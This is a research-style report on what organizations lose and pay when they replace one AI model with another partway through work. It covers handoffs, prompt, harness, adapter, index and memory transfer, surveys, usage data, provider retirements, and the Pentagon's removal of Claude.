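If a company changes models halfway through its invoices and the results get worse, the replacement may be weak, or the handoff may have gone badly. A drill can separate the two by running the same invoices in several ways on the copy of the accounting system. These invented results show how:

| Run | Invoices correct |
|---|---|
| Incumbent works alone | 90% |
| Incumbent stops halfway and resumes from its own summary | 89% |
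| Replacement takes over with the full record | 80% |
| Replacement takes over with a summary | 84% |
| Replacement starts from the beginning | 87% |

The clean start shows that the replacement itself accounts for only 3 of the 10 points between the first and third rows. The handoff accounts for the other 7, and a summary would recover 4 of those. The second row measures the effect of summarizing when the model doesn't change. Without that row, the company might blame the new model for facts that any summary would have lost.

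The company should also calculate the cost of a restart, including the cost of the incumbent model's discarded half of the work. If restarting is cheaper and more accurate than continuing, as it was for Haiku and Opus, the sensible policy in an outage is to restart each interrupted invoice.

All these runs have to use the same invoices, because quick tasks finish before any handoff can happen. Haiku alone fixed 60.7% of the bugs that took long enough for a switch from Haiku to Opus, but 54.6% of those that took long enough for a switch the other way. A company that compared its interrupted invoices with all its invoices would mistake some of the difference in difficulty between the two groups for an effect of switching.

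How much the handoff matters depends on how often it happens. If 40 invoices are in progress when the model changes, a 7-point loss causes about 3 extra failures, once. The 3-point gap between the models causes 90 extra failures in every month of 3,000 invoices. A router that changes models partway through a tenth of the invoices would add another 21 failures each month, so the company should report the handoff loss and the gap between the models separately rather than as one switching cost.

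Quizzing the replacement model on the record can show whether it has understood the work so far, but may not show how well it will continue. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested models on unfinished software work and found that those best at recovering earlier evidence were not necessarily the best at continuing the task.

Restarting is safe on the copy but can be dangerous in live work. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the supplier the receipt. The first model pays, but a second model takes over before the receipt is sent. If the second model starts again, it pays the supplier a second time. If it finds the payment and reports the task as finished, the supplier never gets the receipt.

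Their remedy is a set of checks in the harness. Before the second model proposes anything, the software uses the system's own confirmations to list what is already done and what remains. The model then submits a plan for all the remaining work, and the software rejects any plan that repeats a payment or leaves something out. The software accepts the task as complete only if new confirmations cover every item on the list. In tests on five sets of tool-using tasks, GPT-5.5 took over from the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. The pair scored 58.9% on average with an ordinary takeover and 70.8% with the checks, compared with 69.6% when GPT-5.5 did everything.

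The checks depend on a complete list of outstanding changes, but when Deng and colleagues audited the list, the software had found only 62 of 68. Two of the six omissions led the software to wrongly mark tasks as complete. After any live handoff, a clerk should therefore still review every invoice that was in progress, starting with those on which the incumbent had already made a payment.

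## What does a new model inherit from the old one?

Once the interrupted invoices are handled, the new model still inherits the old one's prompts, tools, search index, memory file and any fine-tuned weights. Each of these can suit one model better than another, and some are much harder to fix than others.

### Prompts

Some lines of a prompt state company policy, such as the payment limit, and any model needs them. Others are fixes that engineers added after the old model made mistakes, and with a new model these may have no effect or cause new mistakes.

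*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt tuned for one model also helps others. Lesort and colleagues gave eight models the same one-line instruction to find the best move in a chess puzzle, then used six programs to search automatically for better prompts. The searches found an improved prompt for seven of the models. They then tried each of these seven prompts, unchanged, on the seven other models, using 559 test puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 trials, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

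A prompt that greatly improved the model it was tuned for did not necessarily help others. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, from 26.3% to 33.9%, but its prompt made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven other models.

These trials compare a borrowed prompt with a one-line instruction, but a company deciding whether to retune needs to compare it with a prompt tuned for the replacement model. The results of that comparison differ by model. No borrowed prompt gave Flash Lite a statistically significant gain, so a company that moved to it with an old prompt would probably have missed most of the 7.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, went from 14.5% to 17.6% with Jev's prompt, while the best search run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%. Lesort and colleagues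 picked each prompt by its score on the test puzzles, which inflates its score on the model it came from.

Other experiments also found that the result depends on the pair of models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on another, using a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and most changes were neutral or negative. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts containing shortened examples usually worked on other models, but one model's prompt failed on all five of the others. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that the best order for a prompt's examples on a small model was almost unrelated to the best order on a large one, with a correlation of 0.05.

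*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio repairs its prompts when it changes models. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run broader regression tests, and if any of those fail, they add the failures to the test set and start again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and later ones took a couple of weeks. The invoice company could speed up this process by recording why it added each line of its prompt, so that engineers know which lines are policy and which are old repairs they can try deleting.

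### Tools and the rest of the harness

Tool descriptions become fitted to a model in the same way, and some software makers maintain a separate set for each model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex has different prompts and tool settings for different OpenAI models. OpenHands, which works with several providers, has separate tool presets for Gemini and GPT-5. OpenAI can also update Codex's settings from its own servers on the day it releases a model. A customer who moves to the provider's next model may therefore have some of the adjustments made for them, while one who switches to a rival does not.

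In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heavily tuned harness still helps when the model changes. They had a program rewrite an agent's harness over several rounds to help one small model fix software bugs. They then gave ten of these harnesses, unchanged, to two larger models. The average benefit was close to zero. With DeepSeek V3.2, eight of the ten did worse than the plain harness the program had started from.

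One harness was a clear exception, raising the share of bugs that Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed from 13.9% to 21.0%. With the plain harness, Qwen had edited code through shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark could destroy the whole edit. The tuned harness included an editing tool that avoided this problem, and that tool explained all eight tasks that went from failure to success. With another harness, full of corrections for the small model's own habits, Qwen fixed 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that repairs carry over when they address errors common to many models, but not when they address one model's quirks. That explanation fits the cases they examined, but there were only a few.

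Harnesses transferred better in two other studies. *Harness^2* (2026) reports that a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash improved three other models on both coding and office tasks. On coding, the gain was 17.3 points for GLM-5 but only 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the weaker Haiku 4.5's score by 5.6 points. Both studies compare the tuned harness with a default one, so the gains depend partly on how poorly the default suited the new model.

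Adapting an old harness may be quicker than building a new one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best adapted harness scored 22.8% with Qwen and 33.0% with DeepSeek after two more rounds of tuning. The best harness built from scratch in two rounds scored 17.9% and 24.4%. The comparison is biased towards adaptation, though, because the best adapted harness was chosen from ten and the best new one from only two.

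The model's developer can also reduce the problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, describes tests of the model in eight harness set-ups and claims that its performance does not depend on any one of them. If independent tests confirm this, the model should need less retuning when it replaces another.

### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning fits the workflow to a model most tightly, because the result is a change to the model itself. A common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where a layer of the original multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by

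W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. In an example from *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalized models on phones, the adapter has 17.4 million trained numbers and the original model 1.7 billion.

The adapter may not fit a new model. In one upgrade in *Heirloom*, the new model has fewer layers, three-quarters of them are a different type, and its vocabulary is numbered differently, so much of the old adapter has nothing to attach to. Even when an update keeps the same shape, the adapter may work poorly, because BA is a correction to the old W and the new W may need a different one. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that when adapters trained on one version of Llama 3.1 8B were attached to several updated versions, the results depended on how the model had changed.

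The straightforward fix is to train a new adapter on the original examples. The invoice company can do this because its ledger holds years of invoices with the correct entries. A company that has deleted its examples can use the old model to train the new adapter. *GRAFT* (2026) describes one such method, Trans-LoRA, which generates artificial tasks from a few samples and trains the new adapter to imitate the old model's answers. This requires a working copy of the old model, so it is no longer possible once the provider has withdrawn that model. For a company that still has both the examples and the old adapter, *GRAFT* proposes starting the new training from the old adapter.

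### Search indexes

The index of old invoices needs repair only if the embedding model changes, in which case the company has to convert every stored item. A half-converted index can keep running with no sign of a problem.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured the damage as part of a larger study of agents' memory. They wrote 48 artificial work histories with 160 questions each, covering plain facts, facts that changed, contradictions and links between events. The answers were random codes, so a model could find them only in the history. In this test, the agent stored each history as short passages and used an index to retrieve eight of them for each question. Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model from one version to the next:

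| Index | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 42.6% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% |
| New version throughout | 54.5% |

The half-converted index delivered only 5.0 of the 11.9 points available from the upgrade. The database gave no error, because both versions represent each passage as 1,024 numbers and it accepts any list of that length. The numbers mean different things in the two versions, so comparing them across versions ranks the passages badly.

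A company can avoid this by building a complete second index and switching over when it is ready, which cost about 1.3 cents per history in the study. For very large collections, *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes a small trained converter that translates each new query into the old model's numbers. The converter kept 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full rebuild at less than a hundredth of the cost. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that such methods only postpone the rebuild, but postponing it is enough for a two-week drill or an outage.

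### Notes and records

An agent's memory file is harder to judge, because the old model wrote it and decided what to leave out. Goyal and Ray's main experiment tested whether one model can use another's memory. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and stored the histories in four formats. The full transcript and the indexed passages keep the original words. In the other two formats, a model writes either free-form notes up to a size limit or fixed-schema records such as "project A, deadline, Friday".

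Both models wrote notes and records for every history, and both answered questions from each other's. If model A wrote the memory and B takes over, the retained performance after the swap is

RPAS(A→B) = (B's accuracy with A's memory − chance) / (B's accuracy with its own memory − chance)

A value of 1 means that B does as well with the inherited memory as with its own. Chance is effectively zero here because the answers are random codes. The transcript and the passages have no author, so they have only one score for each reader:

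| Format | Reader | With its own memory | With the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | Llama | 71.2% | |
| Full transcript | Qwen | 91.0% | |
| Indexed passages | Llama | 53.5% | |
| Indexed passages | Qwen | 56.5% | |

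The records hardly changed, whichever model wrote them. But Qwen scored 13.3 points lower when it inherited Llama's notes (RPAS 0.72), and Llama scored 9.9 points higher when it inherited Qwen's notes (RPAS 1.26).

Averaging the two directions hides this difference. A loss of 28% one way and a gain of 26% the other average to a loss of about 1%. Goyal and Ray's own calculation, which takes the ratio for each history before averaging, gives a gain of 1.5%. A company switches in only one direction at a time, so it could see a large loss or gain even though either average would suggest that switching is harmless.

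On average, models in these figures are more accurate with their own notes than with another model's, but by only 1.7 points. Which model wrote the notes matters more, because Qwen writes better ones. Either model correctly answers about 47% of questions from Qwen's notes and fewer than 38% from Llama's. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the facts needed for the answers, while Llama's kept 65% despite taking up more space. Having the new model rewrite the old notes in its own style didn't help.

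Models did not do much better with their own notes, so the notes did not make them hard to replace here by being difficult for other models to use. The successor to a weak note-taker did badly because the notes had gaps that no later model could fill.

The company's staff would notice the change in accuracy from before the swap, which RPAS also doesn't measure. If Qwen replaces Llama and keeps the old notes, accuracy falls by under 4 points, from 37.6% to 33.9%. The rest of the 13.3-point loss is improvement that the company expected from a better model and didn't get. In the other direction, accuracy goes from 47.2% to 47.5%, so the staff would see no change despite the strong RPAS. A drill should report the accuracy before the swap as well as the ratio.

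### What it costs to repair a memory

The study's second measure, cost to recover, is the price of the cheapest repair that brings the new model back to a set share of its accuracy with its own memory:

CTR(X) = lowest cost of any repair after which accuracy is at least X × accuracy with own memory

Goyal and Ray set X at 90%, 95% and 99%, and treated the cost as infinite if no repair they tried reached the target. They counted computing costs only, so the measure leaves out the engineers' time and any work lost while the repair is under way. These are the numbers of histories that reached the 90% target, with the median cost of those that did:

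| Repair | Llama's memory, Qwen takes over | Qwen's memory, Llama takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes from the notes alone | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Rebuild the notes from the full history | 34 of 48, $0.76 | 0 of 48 |
| Re-embed the passages | 48 of 48, $0.013 | 48 of 48, $0.013 |
| Rebuild the records | 48 of 48, about $0 | 48 of 48, about $0 |

Rewriting Llama's notes failed because the rewrite could not recover facts that Llama had left out. Goyal and Ray traced the losses by giving the reading model first the right stored note and then the original event. Answers from notes fell 58 points short of perfect, with 47 points lost when a model wrote the notes, 4 when the agent searched them, and 8 at the final reading. For indexed passages, most of the shortfall came from the search.

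Qwen fixed most cases when it rebuilt the notes from the full history. Llama fixed none because every attempt hit its output length limit, though a higher limit might have changed that. The notes Llama inherited from Qwen were already better on average than its own, so keeping them was the cheapest option. Rewriting them probably did harm, since Llama dropped exact codes from 46% of the notes it rewrote in a separate test. A company should therefore test inherited notes before paying to repair them.

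Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray committed to four predictions, each of an effect larger than 5 points. Two held up. The half-converted index was 7.0 points worse than the full one, and repairs from the full history beat repairs from the notes alone by 8.9 points. The other two predictions were that performance with notes would drop after a swap, and that it would drop more than with fixed-schema records. The results supported neither, because both were tested on the average of the two swap directions. The losses and gains in single directions were outside the planned tests. They are far too large to be noise across 48 histories, but they come from one pair of models.

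Both models are also small by current standards, and a stronger model may leave fewer gaps in its notes. The histories are artificial and fit within a single prompt. The fixed-schema records had a further advantage because Goyal and Ray designed the schema around the kinds of fact in the histories. At the invoice company, a supplier's payment terms would fit into a field, but a warning that one warehouse signs for deliveries a day late in December probably wouldn't, so it would be missing from the record whichever model was used.

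The invoice company could use fixed fields for the facts it can predict, keep the rest as notes, and store the original history in case the notes need rebuilding. That history contains supplier data, so it needs limited access and a deletion date. The replacement model doesn't have to read the history during normal work, and it might copy the old model's habits if it did.

A short test before a swap can reveal a bad memory, but it can't confirm that a memory is good. Goyal and Ray found that the score on 20 questions predicted the score on the other 140 with a typical error of about 10 points. A test with that error can show that most of the suppliers' terms are missing, but it is far too imprecise to detect a loss of 3 points.

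### Agents that exchange internal states

In a workflow with several agents, a new model also inherits a way of communicating with the other agents. If one agent writes the order number and amount in plain text, a replacement model can usually read them. In some experimental systems, the first agent instead sends the second its internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes while processing a task. This saves the time of writing and rereading a message. A small trained interface converts the sender's numbers into a form the receiver can use.

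Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatBridge*, tested what happens to such an interface when the sender changes. They used very small versions of Qwen and Llama on maths problems and on choosing the next action in a simulated household. The receiver saw only the message and a fixed instruction, not the problem. A Qwen receiver solved 12.0% of the maths problems with the original sender, 0.7% when a new sender used the old interface, and 0.5% with no message. Across the two receivers, the new sender kept between 1.5% and 10% of the benefit of communication on the maths problems and none of it on the household task.

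To fix this, they put a third model, the Bridge, between the sender and the receiver. One interface connects the sender to the Bridge and another connects the Bridge to the receiver, so replacing one agent means retraining only the interface on its side. For ten agents running different models to all exchange messages, they would need 90 direct interfaces, one for each sender-receiver pair, but only 20 through a Bridge. With the right interfaces in place, the small models averaged 14.8% on maths and 27.3% on the household task. Communication worked again, but accuracy was still far too low for practical use.

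A faster version of the system scored higher, at 18.0% and 36.6%, but it builds the receiver's input directly from the task text, without using the sender's internal states. Its scores are therefore identical whichever model is the sender, so they aren't good evidence that a message still works after the sender is swapped. Even in the slower version, the Bridge receives the task text and may account for part of the accuracy. However, removing the sender's interface in one set-up cut accuracy on maths from 11.0% to 2.5%, which suggests that the message matters there.

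The invoice company is unlikely to face this problem soon, because providers of rented models generally don't give customers access to internal states. If it ran open models on its own machines, it would need to weigh the time saved against the fact that its clerks couldn't read the messages. It would also have a new part that is hard to replace, because changing the Bridge may mean retraining the interfaces on both sides, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

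## What have real changes of model cost organizations?

Surveys and news reports give some idea of how long it takes to repair an existing workflow after changing its model. They mostly give the time in weeks or months and rarely include costs in dollars. Many of the figures come from companies that sell ways to make switching easier.

### What companies report after a swap

In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the previous year while keeping the rest of the application. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, 36% said it took more than a month, and 13% said it took almost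 no effort.

The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55% of those who had swapped. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model. These outcomes are very different, because a company that reworked its application may now have a second usable model, while one that went back has spent the money and still has only the first.

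The survey is probably small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that 101 people answered the questions on running agents in the June round. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical. If the October round was about the same size, about 47 respondents had swapped a model, and the 13% amounts to six people. With so few respondents, sampling error alone means the share needing more than a month could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. Marshall says the 45% has not changed significantly since September, but with samples this small, only a change of about 20 points would count as significant. The 70% is more robust because even the low end of its range is 57%, so swaps that take weeks look normal among the people who answered.

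Weeks are also hard to convert into money without knowing how many people worked on the swap. At an invented rate of $4,000 per engineer per week, a five-week swap at the invoice company would cost $20,000 with one engineer and $60,000 with three. That difference would decide whether the company replaced the agent that approves duplicate invoices, but both swaps would appear in the survey as "more than a month". The survey question also covered only engineering work, so the answers exclude the clerks' extra hours, security reviews and any lost output.

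Respondents described only swaps their companies chose to attempt. The other 53% may include companies that had no reason to swap and companies that gave up after looking at the work involved. VentureBeat did not ask why companies swapped, which parts they reworked or whether they used a gateway, so the survey can't show which preparations help.

### What companies expect a swap to cost

Other surveys measure how hard people expect a switch to be. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports on an IBM study of 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries, conducted between February and April 2026. In the study, 71% said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 91% said they did not fully understand what their organization depended on across vendors, models and infrastructure. So at least 62% gave both answers, which means that most of the executives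 who expected difficulty did so without fully understanding what they would have to move.

Executives surveyed by Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, were more confident, with 89% believing they could switch AI vendors within a month. The two results are compatible, since a difficult switch can still take less than a month.

The two groups may also have had different tasks in mind. The software company Stacklok's white paper *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) describes how agent definitions, stored memory, test suites and security rules can end up in formats that only one vendor's platform can run. Moving these takes more work than changing the model in one application. Zapier and Stacklok both benefit from worry about lock-in, since Zapier advertises its product as a way to replace models without re-engineering and Stacklok's paper argues for buying an open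 platform.

An anticipated cost is an estimate made before the swap, by someone who may forget the security review or fear a failure that an engineer could fix in an hour. A reported cost comes from experience, but it depends on memory and covers only the swaps that went ahead. Zapier's 89% and VentureBeat's 36% therefore can't be combined into a measure of overconfidence, especially as they come from different people answering different questions. To measure overconfidence, a company would have to write down a prediction for one workflow before swapping its model.

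A company that uses several models may still find it hard to switch between them. Stacklok cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of respondents ran three or more model families in production, up from 68% a year earlier. Suppose the invoice company uses one model for invoices, another for customer emails and a third for writing code, and has never tried any of them in another's job. It would count towards the 81% while depending on all three providers.

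### Costs that companies pay in advance

Companies that talk publicly about model swaps rarely disclose what they cost, but they describe what they changed to make the next one cheaper. Ren Zhang, PayPal's global head of AI product, told VentureBeat that the company has had to change the model in an application "many times". While developing a shopping agent, PayPal switched to a smaller, faster model and then fine-tuned it, which improved accuracy, but not enough. PayPal did this work in internal testing, before the agent reached customers, so the case shows what adapting a model involves but provides no evidence about lost sales. The company later decided to fine-tune less, because fine-tuning needs a specialist team and has to be repeated for every new model.

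Box, which sells software for storing and managing documents, has put its effort into testing. Ben Kus, its chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. He sees larger differences between harnesses than between the leading models, so Box tests models and harnesses in combination. This multiplies the work, since four models and three harnesses make twelve set-ups to evaluate.

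6sense checks every new agent in seven areas and minimizes the parts that are hardest to move, according to IT Brew. The drug company Sanofi built a central data store and its own internal AI system with two outside partners, partly to avoid being locked into vendors' contracts. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, says the company is still working out how to prepare for "disentanglement".

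All of these companies incur part of their switching cost before any switch, by spending engineers' time on tests or giving up some of the accuracy that fine-tuning might have brought. VentureBeat's question would not capture those earlier costs. Some of the 13% who found a swap almost effortless may have done the work a year earlier, while others may have had an application that was easy to switch.

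Even Tetrate, which sells a router that switches models automatically, advises some care. Its co-founder Varun Talwar told a VentureBeat conference that it is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Its customers start with one team and extend the router only if answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. At the same event, Sudhanshu Bist of the freelance marketplace Upwork said he would happily let a small model finish a larger one's work in an open-source coding challenge, but in production he would "probably stick to the existing model".

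A company can find out some of its switching cost before it signs a contract. Stacklok recommends asking a vendor to export the agents, their memory, the test results and the security rules, and to explain in writing what leaving would involve. The customer then runs the export before committing. This tests whether the parts can be moved, but not whether another model works well with them. Customers of Builder.ai, a software company that collapsed in 2025, could not access their own systems and data, a problem that no replacement model would have solved.

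### What OpenRouter's traffic can show

Usage data avoids the weaknesses of asking people, but it is harder to interpret. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to models from many providers, so its customers can change models with little reconnecting work. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites a study of its traffic between May and September 2025. Closed models, whose developers keep the trained weights private, processed about 80% of all tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. (Taboga puts the difference at around six times, though those two prices make it eight.)

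Taboga concludes that customers were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid the cost of migrating. That may be true of some, but a customer might also pay eight times as much because the missing 10% of performance matters in its work. Economists have the same difficulty when they infer switching costs from purchases. New customers would help separate the two explanations because they have nothing to migrate. If they chose closed models as often as existing customers did, migration costs could not explain much of the preference. The totals Taboga cites don't distinguish new customers from existing ones.

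His more recent figures seem to show the opposite of reluctance. They cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All traffic, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four labs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two-thirds in six months, but traffic to their models nearly tripled. Even if every customer that used those models in January had stayed and roughly tripled its use, enough new work on other models would still have brought the share down to about 23%. The table therefore doesn't show whether customers switched a great deal or not at all.

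Tokens are also a poor measure of work. Taboga notes that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote about 130 million tokens in a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. If customers moved half their work from a typical model to one that writes twice as much, the new model would account for two-thirds of the tokens.

To detect switching, OpenRouter would have to record which model each customer used for the same application before and after a price change. Even then, it couldn't see engineers rewriting prompts. Its customers already have something like a gateway, so they probably find switching easier than companies that connect directly to one provider.

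A single customer's move can be more informative than the totals. Taboga cites a report that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If Lindy judged the move correctly, switching cost it less than it saved, possibly far less. But Lindy's decision is weak evidence about smaller customers, because the saving from a cheaper model grows with the amount of work, while the cost of rewriting a prompt mostly doesn't.

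### When the provider retires the model

When a provider retires a model, customers must switch to another by the shutdown date. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, requests to these models return an error because OpenAI doesn't redirect them to a newer model. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day.

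The main version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so a company that adopted it immediately had about 16 months before the shutdown. A six-week swap would use up nearly a tenth of that time. A company that adopted the model a year late has only four months.

The recommended replacements can raise or lower the price. Suppose each invoice takes 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For 3,000 invoices a month, the invoice company would pay $21 on GPT-5 mini, $75 on GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends in its place, and $7.50 on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. The two newer models differ by $67.50 a month, or $810 a year. That would pay for about one day of an engineer's time at the rate above, so at this volume the time spent testing a replacement matters far more than the model's price.

 

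TecAdmin says that changing the model's name is enough for most code, but in VentureBeat's survey, only 13% of people who had swapped a model found it almost effortless. Both can be true, because code that runs without errors may still produce worse work. Some settings also change between versions from the same provider. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning setting that isn't among the listed options for Terra and Luna, and Terra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer interface.

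### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department's own decision forced it to replace Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department would not accept a supplier's limits on lawful use.

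On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products. He also designated the company a supply-chain risk, on 3 March according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Anthropic called the designation unlawful and sued.

The dispute showed the department's leaders how dependent they were. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fortune (2026) that he had worried about the software failing or refusing a request during a conflict, and that the leadership was alarmed at being "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

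Forecasts of the difficulty varied, partly because people were forecasting different things. In February an unnamed senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products used in operations against Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

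Most of the early evidence of the effects comes from anonymous sources in the Reuters report. One official said staff were using Excel to do by hand some data searches that Claude used to do. Another said developers were frustrated at losing Anthropic's coding tool, but that they shouldn't rely on a single tool. Two people said Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform run by the software company Palantir, used prompts and workflows built with the coding tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The people who spoke to Reuters worked closely with these systems, but many preferred Claude and opposed the order.

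A Pentagon technologist said some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to create new automated workflows. If so, the switching cost kept growing after the order to switch.

Suppliers also began switching. An investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his firm's portfolio companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He spoke within days of the ban, so his account shows how soon the companies started switching but not how long it took.

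In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Michael as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Neither gave measurements, and the replacement models had changed between the two accounts.

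The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of systems, the remaining 10% could contain most of the difficult work.

An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This twelvefold gap mostly reflects a difference in harnesses, so it doesn't measure the loss from removing Claude. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Putting Claude on that platform would not have fixed either problem.

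On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* republished the BBC's report. The official was answering the BBC's questions, after people including former defence officials and contractors had said that the department was still using Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several of these people asked not to be named.

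The official statement and the anonymous accounts could both be true, since the department could have stopped using Claude that weekend. The accounts fit less well with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. Multiple sources told the BBC that Claude had been embedded in Maven. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's report, says Claude worked there alongside other language models. Michael may have counted work as moved once a replacement was available, while the BBC's sources may have considered whether anybody still used Claude. One side may also have been wrong.

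If the official statement is accurate, removal took a little over seven months from Hegseth's announcement, about five weeks longer than planned. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems were "not just plug and play". Technical difficulty probably explains part of the delay. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the deadline was set, and some staff were deliberately slow, so seven months isn't a good estimate of how long the engineering alone would have taken.

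It also does not show the effect of a sudden loss, such as the mid-conflict failure Michael feared, because the department could keep using Claude while it prepared replacements. No published account gives the total cost or compares the department's output before and after the change.

### Withdrawals that ended early

Some users delayed because they expected the order to be reversed. The head of technology at one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would go slowly, betting on an agreement before the deadline. No agreement came in time, but on 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the government's broader restrictions. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Whether the delay helped the agency therefore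 depends on which restrictions applied to it.

Government restrictions also interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The government lifted them weeks later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The length of an interruption is a poor guide to its cost, because a company with a tested fallback might have lost an afternoon while one without might have sent weeks of work back to its staff. To measure its own cost, a company would need records of the work it finished before, during and after the interruption.

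Users of the coding tool Cursor had more warning, and they didn't lose the models. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice provided in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service.

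On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models. Because the planned cutoff never took effect, it produced no evidence about what losing the models would have cost.

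It did make users decide whether to prepare. They could have moved to another model within Cursor, or kept using OpenAI's models outside it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) says OpenAI had outlined several ways to do so. The first option replaces the model, while the second may replace part of the harness, and a team could find either harder.

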